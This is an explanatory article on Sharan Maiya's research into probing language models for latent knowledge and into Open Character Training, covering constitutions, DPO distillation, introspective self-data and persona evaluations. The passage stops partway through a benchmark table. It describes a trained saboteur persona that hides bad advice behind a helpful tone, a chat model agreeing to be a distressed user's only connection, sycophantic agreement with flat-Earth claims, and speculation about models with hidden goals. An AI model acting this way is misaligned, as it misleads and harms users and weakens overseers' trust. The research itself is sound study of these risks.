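# Sharan Maiya's research on character training and on probing language models for knowledge

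## Sharan Maiya's work and the ideas behind it

Sharan Maiya is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies large language models, the systems that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Maiya is the lead author of the first openly published method for *character training*, the part of a model's development in which an AI company gives its assistant a particular manner and apparent values. Maiya has also worked on how to find out what a model has learned by examining the numbers it computes internally, because the text it writes can be a poor guide.

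### Papers and collaborators

Maiya's work on internal knowledge came first. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix for a technique that often detects irrelevant features of a text instead of whether the text is true. They posted the paper in July 2024 and published it that year at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. Maiya shared first authorship with Walter Laurito and Grégoire Dhimoïla, and listed affiliations with Cambridge and Cadenza Labs, the group that hosts the paper's code.

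In March 2025, Maiya and three Cambridge colleagues released a second paper, *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It applied similar tools to models that grade pieces of writing, and appeared as a long paper at the ACL conference in Vienna that July. Maiya's affiliations on the paper were Cambridge's Language Technology Lab and the Cambridge Collective Intelligence & Design Group.

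Two more papers appeared in November 2025. One, which Maiya co-wrote, presents a benchmark for testing lie detectors on language models. The other, *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), is a preprint dated 3 November that presents a complete method for training character. The researchers also released the models and data it produced. Maiya did this work as a fellow of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors. The co-authors were Henning Bartsch of MATS, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who advised Maiya on the project, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Maiya also had support from a British doctoral training centre for the use of AI to study environmental risks.

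### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any document, and so it can imitate almost any speaker who might appear in one. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of why assistants behave as they do, a model learns to simulate characters at this stage, and later training refines one of them, "the Assistant". Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives the model goals of its own, separate from the character's, and worries that the account may fit less well as that training gets longer.

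That later training is called *post-training*. Much of it relies on comparing responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces much of the human judgement with the model's own criticism of its responses, guided by a list of written principles.

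The result is a speaker with a recognisable character, or *persona*, which includes its manner and the values and beliefs it appears to hold. Researchers can study how a model behaves without settling whether it believes anything. Maiya and colleagues describe the usual assistant persona as "targeted, yet under-specified". Developers aim for a helpful assistant, but that aim leaves much undecided about how it should talk.

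They give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the standard version replies that it can't help with that. Maiya's team trained other versions to have different personas. These also refuse, but the sarcastic one makes a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone.

Changes in a chatbot's manner can be harmful. Maiya and colleagues list cases where chatbots threatened users or flattered them excessively, and treat these as failures of character. Anthropic's *assistant axis* study of several open-weights models also starts from the observation that personas can be unstable. For example, a normally professional model may start to amplify a user's delusions.

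### Three ways to change a persona

The easiest way to give a model a persona is to ask for one. A user can write "Acting as a burnt out employee, write me an email", an example Lambert uses to introduce the subject in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training. A company can do the same with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, and the persona depends on instructions that later parts of the conversation may contradict.

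*Activation steering* works inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them on to the next. Researchers can find a direction in this space of numbers that goes with a trait and then push the model along it. Lambert sets out the recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". To get a vector for sycophancy, say, a strong language model first writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out flattery and one meant to suppress it. The target model responds under both, and the researchers average its activations over each response at some layer $\ell$. They then subtract one group's mean from the other's:

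$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of flattering responses, $S^-$ the set of plain ones, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ the averaged activation for response $i$. Whatever the two groups have in common should roughly cancel, leaving the part that goes with flattery. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations $h_\ell$ at every step:

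$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. It is unclear how large $\alpha$ can usefully be, but Lambert cites work suggesting that beyond some point a larger $\alpha$ starts to reduce the effect.

The third way is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of the character one wants. This changes the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine its computations, so the persona is there at the start of every conversation without any instruction. Character training is a form of fine-tuning. It uses the standard post-training algorithms, and most of the work goes into the data, which has sometimes meant removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training text. Data meant to produce one personality can easily produce something else. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of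 character training*, a post about the project with Maiya, says that a character is easy to imprint on a model and that the hard part is making sure the data match one's intentions.

Lambert suggests in his chapter that character training alone may not be enough, either, because a model can drift slowly over a long conversation. He describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues, the team behind the assistant-axis study, in which a simulated user in emotional distress talked at length with Llama 3.3 70B. The model's activations moved steadily away from the region typical of the default assistant. By the sixteenth turn, when the user wanted it to be "just you and me forever", the model agreed and offered to be the user's only connection. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move in that direction, the model instead warned the user against isolation. Lambert's caution seems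 right, though the experiment used an ordinary chat model that had not been through Maiya's method.

Character training has a different aim from two related fields with similar vocabulary. Developers use collections such as PersonaHub, which contain thousands of invented personas, to make training data more varied, whereas character training refines one personality. Research on *personalisation* fits an assistant to each user, but Maiya and colleagues want broad values and mannerisms that stay the same whoever is asking.

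### Reading activations

Steering alters activations. A *probe* only reads them. It is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. In its basic form it computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted during the probe's training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher runs many statements through the model, records the activations, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Because the probe is so simple, it has little ability to work out the answer for itself. If it does well on statements it has not seen, the information was probably already there in the activations in an accessible form.

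Maiya and colleagues, writing on probes, give several reasons to distrust the answer a model gives when asked directly, mostly from the use of models as judges. The wording of the prompt and the order of the two candidates can bias a verdict. A required format can also distort the reply, and reasoning at length beforehand can obscure or change the judgement. Laurito and colleagues add a more worrying reason. People reward answers they find convincing, so a model fine-tuned on human preferences may learn to repeat human biases or write persuasive falsehoods. In all these cases, the model may represent the right answer internally but write a different one. Researchers call such internal information *latent knowledge*.

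The obvious way to train the probe requires people to label each statement as true or false. But people have biases too, and on some questions nobody knows the answer. Laurito and colleagues also point out that a probe trained on human labels could end up tracking the model's representation of what humans believe. They therefore work with *unsupervised* probes, which need no labels. These probes rely on *contrast pairs*, in which the same statement appears twice, ending once in "This statement is true" and once in "This statement is false". The two versions are nearly identical, so the difference between their activations should isolate what separates them, including which version fits what the model has learned.

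If a model can simulate many personas, a probe might find what one of them would consider true, which may differ from what the model represents as true more generally. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve this problem.

In both the probing papers and the character paper, Maiya and colleagues avoid taking a model's statements about itself at face value. They do not present the papers as parts of one programme, so this connection is only an observation about the results. In the character paper, they cite earlier studies in which a model's answers about its own personality matched people's impressions of it only weakly. In one of those studies, giving a model a persona through a prompt mainly changed its self-descriptions and had much less effect on its behaviour. Maiya and colleagues therefore test character through *revealed preferences*, the traits a model adopts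 when it has a choice. Yet their training method makes heavy use of text in which a model describes its own character. Such descriptions can be useful as training material without being reliable as evidence, but training on them makes a model's account of itself an even worse test of its character than usual.

### What the companies had disclosed

Before November 2025, outsiders could learn a fair amount about what companies wanted from character training but much less about how they did it. Anthropic (2023) explained that it trained models with a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language. One began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The principles were for comparing responses, and most concerned their content. According to Anthropic, the resulting models were less evasive than earlier ones and often explained their refusals.

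A year later, Anthropic described a wider aim in *Claude's Character* (2024). The company wrote that avoiding harm is only a small part of what people admire in someone's character, and mentioned curiosity, telling the truth without unkindness, and seeing several sides of a question. Claude 3 was its first model to go through character training. Amanda Askell, who leads this work at Anthropic, outlined the procedure in a podcast interview that Lambert reproduces. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes questions people might ask that are relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they express the trait. The process uses no human data, though Anthropic said its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

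OpenAI instead published a Model Spec, first released in 2024, that describes how its models should behave. Lambert thinks outsiders learn more from a document like this than from a list of training principles, because it states what the developer intended and they can compare the model with it. It doesn't show how hard the company works to make the model comply. A company could get a better result by closely following a mediocre specification than by mostly ignoring an excellent one.

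So the goals and the outline of one method were public, but the data, settings and tests were not. An academic who wanted to know whether character training makes a model more honest, or easier to manipulate, had nothing to rerun. Disclosure has grown since. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. But it is again mainly a statement of intent, and Lambert still judged character training "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026".

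### Why Maiya and Lambert wanted an open method

Maiya and colleagues wrote that developers outside the leading companies were still aiming only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, an approach they called a "relatively outdated paradigm". They also wrote that academics had not agreed on how to train or evaluate character, and tended to give models personality questionnaires designed for humans or to shape them with prompts and steering. They thought this mattered because people increasingly rely on assistants, emotionally as well as for work, and so have a stake in the values those assistants show.

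Lambert writes that character training had no clean public recipes or evaluations, a problem he had seen some years earlier in research on learning from human feedback. He had worried then that the research was stalling for lack of shared tools, and he built a public test for one part of it. He admits that being first is good for an academic's career, but says his main purpose is to get people who can speak freely to study something that companies use widely. He is sure that the technique is also used to make models that are "seductive and sycophantic".

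Maiya and colleagues see the greatest potential of character training in giving assistants traits such as curiosity, wisdom and open-mindedness, modelled on people who care deeply about the world and about those they deal with. They present this as a hope. Of the eleven personas they trained, the two closest to this ideal are a "loving" assistant and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. Others are sarcastic, impulsive or sycophantic, and one is a saboteur that hides bad advice behind a helpful tone.

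They defend training the saboteur as a way to study such behaviour and learn to counter it, and they ask other researchers to restrict access to risky personas. They say that they have released all the trained models publicly, but also that they gate access to the weights. Both can be true if people must request access before downloading, but that requirement slows a determined user more than it stops one, particularly when the code and the full recipe are open.

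## How Open Character Training gives a model a persona

Maiya and colleagues start with the chat versions of three small open-weights models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model already has the polite manner of a standard chatbot, so the method has to replace one persona with another. The researchers first write a description of the character. They then train the model to imitate a stronger model playing that character, and finally train it on text it has written about itself.

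The *nonchalant* persona is a convenient example to follow through these stages because it is easy to recognise. When a user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama lists six considerations, including local noise rules and keeping a record of the barking. The fully trained nonchalant version guesses that the dog is bored, suggests a chat through the fence, and adds that the user could just "enjoy the free alarm system".

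### Writing the constitution

The nonchalant constitution has ten sentences, all in the first person. One begins, "I adopt a laid-back and easygoing conversational tone". In others, the assistant plays down the urgency of problems, admits uncertainty without fuss and shrugs off small mistakes. Maiya and colleagues wrote the constitutions by hand and revised them after seeing how early trained models behaved. Some revision is probably unavoidable. In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert warns that some constitutions do not produce a viable model.

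A sentence that starts "I am..." describes a speaker, unlike Anthropic's 2023 principles ("Choose the response which is more..."). A model can therefore act on the sentence directly when it appears in a system prompt, and the next stage depends on this.

There is some evidence that this kind of wording matters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four newer models to prefer modest, reliable payoffs to large, unlikely ones. Some of their twelve versions of the constitution stated what the model is ("I am risk-averse"), while others gave it procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by..."). The statements of identity worked better on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the whole character,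 whereas a procedure is tied to one kind of situation.

By that standard, Maiya's constitutions are mixed. Many of their sentences describe habits, and a few are close to procedures, such as the sarcastic assistant's rule for answering "obvious or overly simplistic questions". Rewriting those sentences as plain statements of identity would be an easy experiment.

Eight of the eleven personas mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful (an assistant that constantly apologises), nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three, flourishing, loving and misaligned, concern values more directly, and Maiya and colleagues treat them as the crucial cases for alignment. The sycophantic persona arguably belongs with them, since under its constitution the assistant drops its own view whenever the user disagrees.

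The flourishing constitution is the longest, with fifteen sentences. It derives largely from one that Kundu and colleagues used in 2023 to study how far the single principle "do what's best for humanity" could shape a model. It describes an assistant that tells people harsh truths when necessary and puts humanity's good above its own interests. The loving constitution instead emphasises warmth, reassurance and avoiding harshness. These two ideals can conflict. In one prompt written for the flourishing persona, a user thanks the assistant and says they now get more from these conversations than from their own children. A warm assistant might simply accept the compliment, but one concerned with the user's life should treat it as a cause for concern.

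The misaligned persona, the saboteur, hides its malice. This makes it useful for research, since an openly malicious model would be easy to catch.

### Learning from a teacher

In the second stage, *distillation*, the model being trained (the *student*) learns to imitate a *teacher*. The teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Maiya and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt containing the constitution, a name, and a description of the teacher as a new AI system with "a deep desire" to express its traits. They found that the name and the word "new" made the teacher take on the character more readily. They also told it not to reveal its traits or comment on them.

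GLM 4.5 Air reasons in writing before it answers, so the researchers began that reasoning with a sentence about making the response fit its character. They left the reasoning and the system prompt out of the training data. Lambert calls this "a bit of a funny training method" that worked very well, and says GLM 4.5 Air was particularly good at following the instructions.

Some of the questions come from LIMA, an existing set of varied requests. For the rest, Maiya and colleagues took each sentence of a constitution, wrote five prompts for it, and had Llama 3.3 70B produce 45 more, for a total of about 500 for a ten-sentence constitution. One prompt for the nonchalant persona reads, "Oops, I sent an embarrassing typo to my boss. Now what?" They say that these tailored prompts greatly reduced the amount of data the student needed.

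The teacher answers every question in character, and the student answers the same question without access to the constitution. The teacher's answer becomes the *chosen* response and the student's becomes the *rejected* one. For a question like the one about the dog, the rejected response would be the student's usual list. The student therefore learns to move away from its default manner as well as towards the new one.

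The training algorithm is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the standard loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_c - r_r)\big), \qquad r_c = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \quad r_r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

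Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the student from before training, and $\sigma$ again maps a number to the range from 0 to 1. The two log-ratios, $r_c$ and $r_r$, measure how much more or less likely each response has become. Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

At the start, the student and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then moves the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3. The relaxed answer is now about seven times as likely, and the list is about a twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, which $\beta$ scales down to 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss falls to about 0.474.

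Because $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly. The gradient from each pair is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\beta(r_c - r_r))$, which is 0.5 at the start and still about 0.38 in this example. Training therefore keeps widening the gap well after the student starts to prefer the relaxed answer.

A known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 would also give a loss of 0.474, even though the response the student is supposed to learn would have become about 150 times less likely. Maiya and colleagues add a second term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, with a weight of 0.1. They say it improves generalisation. It also discourages this failure, because it rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely.

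They also add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty compares these probabilities with the frozen copy's, which discourages changes that the persona doesn't require. The full loss is then

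$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adjusting billions of weights for every persona would be expensive, so the researchers freeze them and train a *LoRA adapter*, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies them. For each weight matrix $W$ that the adapter covers, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

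where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Maiya and colleagues use a rank $r$ of 64 and an $\alpha$ of 128. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size in Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has about 524,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%.

After this stage, Llama already sounds nonchalant. It jokes about the "barking Olympics" and recommends a cup of tea, but it still suggests animal control, the landlord and, if necessary, the police.

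### Alternatives to the preference pairs

The responses in each pair differ in author as well as persona. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, writes every chosen response and the student writes every rejected one, so the student can reduce the loss by copying any of GLM's habits, including those unrelated to nonchalance. One possible remedy is to have the teacher write both responses, one in character and one out of character, so that its habits appear in both.

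The blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* describes an independent replication that replaced DPO with reinforcement learning for the sycophantic persona. The developer trained a separate *reward model* to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to score highly on it. The responses became short and repetitive, often with the same stock opening, and a measure of their variety fell by 43%. A stronger KL penalty and a different starting point removed these problems, but the model then didn't become sycophantic. The developer concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise style instead of character. The original method uses the same kind of pairs, so it could have the same problem, although this was a small experiment and reinforcement learning tends to exploit a flawed score more aggressively than DPO does.

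*On-policy distillation* avoids fixed pairs altogether. The student writes the responses, and the teacher, with the constitution $c$ in its prompt, assigns a probability to each token the student chose. Training then reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. The sum is large when the student writes tokens that the teacher in character would find unlikely. The student gets feedback on every token, and on the kind of text it will actually produce in use. In DPO, by contrast, the good examples are always someone else's.

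The teacher and student models must divide text into tokens in the same way, which makes it awkward to use GLM to teach Llama. The usual solution is to make the teacher a copy of the student, but then the teacher can play the character only as well as the student could with a prompt. If the training also covers a model's written reasoning, the model might learn to keep revealing thoughts out of it.

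Dhoot and colleagues used this approach, with a frozen copy of each model as its own teacher. Their two Gemma students, with 12 and 31 billion weights, came close to matching their prompted teachers. The two Qwen students, with 9 and 27 billion, improved much less. Lambert had also reported, from the project with Maiya, that Qwen's existing personality was harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's. So some of the difficulty seems to come from the model family rather than the algorithm. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first two million tokens of training and then improved sharply.

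Dhoot and colleagues compared their method with DPO, but they trained their DPO models on correct and incorrect answers to a benchmark's questions, not on responses in and out of character. None of these studies has tested both methods on the same constitution with the same tests, so it is not yet clear whether on-policy distillation would improve Maiya's second stage.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b, uses a third approach. The model answers questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers filter out answers or reasoning that don't fit the constitution. They train the model on what remains, with the constitution removed from the prompts, and mix in mathematics and programming problems. They then apply 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution. A judge with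 access to the constitution is less likely to reward style alone than a reward model trained only on pairs of answers, although it will have its own blind spots.

### Training on the model's own account of itself

After distillation, the student behaves nonchalantly but has seen very little text about its character, because the teacher had instructions not to discuss it. In the third stage, Maiya and colleagues have the student write that text, which they call *introspective data*.

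Most of this data is self-reflection. The researchers give the model ten prompts, which ask for things like a letter to an earlier version of itself, a diary entry, a personal backstory and an account of its "true purpose", and collect 1,000 responses to each. In one response, the nonchalant Llama writes an encyclopedia-style biography in which its name stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and lists "eight guiding principles", starting with its easy-going nature.

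When the student writes these principles, its system prompt contains the constitution, so "introspection" here does not mean that it discovers them by examining itself. The researchers use the same prompt that they gave the teacher, with an extra line saying that the student is in a reflective mood. The eight principles are therefore largely a paraphrase of ten sentences in the prompt. The prompt also tells the student not to disclose its traits, but the student plainly does so in the biography. The researchers remove the system prompt before training, so the student learns to give this account of itself without the constitution.

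The remaining data are 2,000 conversations in which the student talks to a copy of itself for ten turns, again with the constitution in the prompt. After each turn, the researchers swap the roles of user and assistant so that the student always writes as the assistant. In half of the conversations they tell the two copies that they have complete freedom, and in the other half they invite them to reflect on themselves. The researchers chose ten turns because shorter conversations were less creative and longer ones were more often "too esoteric to understand". In one conversation, two copies with the flourishing persona discussed where emotional support ends and therapy begins. In another, two sarcastic copies analysed watching paint dry in great detail. For training, the researchers keep only a shorter system prompt, which identifies the other speaker as a copy but leaves out the traits.

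Together these make 12,000 transcripts, or about eight million tokens for a typical persona, compared with about six million in the distillation stage. The researchers train the student on them for one pass with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict each token of a transcript and there are no rejected responses. This trains a second LoRA adapter of the same rank as the first.

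Maiya and colleagues expect this stage to teach details that the constitution leaves out. Its ten sentences leave open, for example, whether a nonchalant assistant is kind or merely lazy. A biography or diary has to fill in some of these details, and thousands of these texts give a broad sample of characters that would fit the constitution. The researchers also draw on two earlier findings. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up traits from text written by another model with the same origin, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Wang and colleagues got assistants to express different beliefs by training them on documents that implied assistants held those beliefs.

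The added stage makes the persona harder to dislodge, but Maiya and colleagues say they can only speculate about why. They mainly compare the distilled student with the same student after training on eight million more tokens of text in character. Any additional text in character might have a similar effect. A fairer control would be an equal amount of ordinary conversation in the same persona. They suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data.

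It would also help to train separate models on the self-reflections and the self-conversations. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations had much more varied prose, and say that this improved what the model wrote after training. But five-sixths of the transcripts are self-reflections, and they did not publish separate scores for each kind.

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 conference paper, offers some evidence on what each stage contributes. It scored Qwen at several points as the model learned the loving persona. Much of the improvement came during distillation, though some versions from partway through that stage scored higher than the one at its end. The highest score came after introspection. For this one persona and model, then, the self-descriptions strengthened a character that distillation had already mostly formed.

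The barking dog example suggests that the last stage can also make a response less helpful. The final version of the nonchalant Llama dropped the distilled version's advice about animal control and the landlord, and ended with "Just roll with it!" Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content, but in this example it changed both, as one might expect from a constitution that treats most problems as not worth worrying about.

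Some alignment researchers have asked whether a model should learn from its own text. Suppose a model has hidden goals and writes about its good values only because doing so serves those goals. Training it on that text could strengthen the connection between the hidden goals and the appealing words. Text from a different model might avoid this, because different internal processes would have produced it. But if a model's values are already good, training it on its own text would help to preserve them. This is speculative, and nothing suggests that Maiya's small models had hidden goals before training. The finding by Cloud and colleagues is a more concrete reason for caution, because if a model's text can carry traits that no reader would notice, introspective data may pass on unwanted traits along with the intended ones.

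Maiya's student model first learns how to behave and is then trained on text about its character. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order, training a model on synthetic documents about its intended values before fine-tuning its behaviour. Li and colleagues found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on what the earlier documents described. This result makes it worth testing whether the text about character should come first in Maiya's method too.

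### What the researchers released

Maiya and colleagues published their code, the training data and an adapter for each of the 33 combinations of model and persona. Each one combines the adapters from distillation and introspection, and users add it to the original model from Meta, Alibaba or Google. Access to the weights is gated, but outside researchers have still been able to study the riskier personas. *Side Effects* used all eleven Qwen adapters, including the misaligned one.

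The release also let others try the method on larger models, which Maiya and colleagues could not afford to train. The developer who replicated the sycophantic persona ran distillation and introspection on both the 8B model and Llama 3.3 70B. After training, the smaller model agreed with a user who claimed the Earth is flat. The larger one praised the user's curiosity but still said the Earth is round. The developer had a small budget and tested mostly one persona, so this is only weak evidence that larger models may need more training or different data to take on a character as fully as the 8B model did.

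## How the trained character was tested, and where it weakens

Maiya and colleagues judged the trained models by their behaviour instead of their self-descriptions. They measured which traits each model preferred to adopt and how easily a user could get it to drop its persona. They also checked whether training had made the models' writing less coherent or their answers less accurate.

### Revealed preferences

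In the first test, a system prompt gives the model two single-word traits, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and tells it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers a request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A judge model reads the answer and decides which trait the model chose. The researchers drew the pairs at random from a list of about 150 traits and collected 25,000 judgments.

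They treated each judgment as a match between two traits and rated the traits with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. If traits A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that the model picks A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If two traits have equal ratings, the model should pick each half the time. If trait A is rated 200 points above trait B, the model should pick A with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5}) \approx 0.76$. A 400-point lead raises this to 0.91. With 25,000 matches, each trait appears more than 300 times, but each pair is compared only about twice, so the ratings are a better guide to a trait's general standing than to any single choice.

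Before character training, most traits had ratings near 1,000, but the three models' rankings differed noticeably. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Training with the loving constitution spread the ratings out and made the three rankings much more alike. Their average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

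Maiya and colleagues conclude that different models converge on the same character. That seems broadly right, but the size of the change is harder to interpret. Chance affects a model's ranking more when its preferences are weak, so some of the apparent convergence may come from stronger preferences being easier to measure. GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher for all three models and the judge in this test, so the models may have converged partly on GLM's version of how a loving assistant writes.

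The test can also distinguish similar personas. The flourishing and loving versions of Llama both moved away from traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing version became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving version became gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. The researchers suggest using these differences to adjust the wording of a constitution.

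They also point out that training suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones, even though the constitutions mostly describe what the assistant should be. They take this as a sign that the model learns the spirit of the constitution. Elo ratings are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise. The evidence is therefore which traits fell, and these were the ones a reader of the constitution would expect.

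### Attempts to break the persona

Maiya and colleagues reasoned that a more deeply learned persona should affect how a model behaves even when it isn't playing a role. They gave each model 500 prompts from PURE-DOVE, a set of English conversations they had not used in training. They then repeated the prompts with eight instructions added, one of which told the model to stop acting and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity".

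To score the responses, the researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model suited to classifying text, to guess which of the eleven personas had written each one. They trained this classifier on responses to the original prompts and measured its F1 score on the rest:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the sarcastic persona, precision $P$ is the share of responses the classifier labels sarcastic that the sarcastic model wrote. Recall $R$ is the share of that model's responses that the classifier labels sarcastic. A high score means the persona is still recognisable after the instruction to drop it.

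Personas set by a system prompt did worst, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores, and those trained with both distillation and introspection did better than those trained with distillation alone.

A model that is sarcastic because of a system prompt is playing a role, so it can reasonably become plain when told to drop the role, but a character-trained model has no role to drop. The comparison with prompting therefore supports the claim that training changes the default. It doesn't show whether the trained model would stop being sarcastic if a user sincerely asked it to, as a good assistant probably should.

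In a second test, the original model answers a question, and the fine-tuned model takes over when the user says "Tell me more". The earlier answer pulls the model back towards its old persona. With distillation alone, F1 was 0.79 on Llama, 0.66 on Qwen and 0.84 on Gemma. Adding introspection raised it to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. This is the clearest evidence that the introspection stage is useful. It may help because the introspective data include long conversations, whereas distillation mostly uses single questions and answers.

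In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied stronger pressure than "Tell me more." They used Maiya's method to train Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Qwen 3 8B as historical figures such as Darwin. They then inserted a false claim the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The character-trained Llama defended the claim 62.3% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a version fine-tuned on 300 questions and answers in character. The character-trained Qwen defended its claims 41.6% of the time.

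So the larger effect does not seem to depend on Maiya's small models. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested the models with a system prompt describing the figure, so they didn't measure whether the persona survives without one. The small training set of 300 examples may also explain part of the gap. When they used probes to check whether the models had come to represent the false claims as true, they found only a small shift. On a scale from 0 for a typical false statement to 1 for a typical true one, character training moved the claims up by 0.124 on Llama, compared with 0.05 for the simpler fine-tuning.

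### Coherence and general ability

Steering can keep a model in character but make its writing less coherent. Maiya and colleagues give an example in which a Llama model steered to be sarcastic answers a question about vaccines with a long run of capital letters and hyphenated insults, while the character-trained version makes a dry joke about YouTube comments. To measure the difference, they had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent of two responses, given the intended persona. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that the character-trained model won.

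| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

On Gemma, character training beat prompting 56.5% of the time, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the result is only about one standard error above an even split. The researchers had noticed that Gemma exaggerates less than the other two models when it follows a persona prompt. For a developer who uses Gemma and mainly wants natural writing, a prompt may be nearly as good.

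GLM's scores may be biased here too, because a judge model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, and the students had learned to imitate GLM. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to score these tests may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters and other judges. The comparison with distillation alone is less exposed to this problem because both versions had learned from GLM. The persona-breaking tests don't use GLM as a judge.

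The researchers also claim that character training does not reduce general ability. They ran three personas on five standard benchmarks and reported that the only notable changes were lower scores for the misaligned persona, but their results do not fully match that summary. The table shows three of the benchmarks: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to; and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

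| Model and benchmark | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
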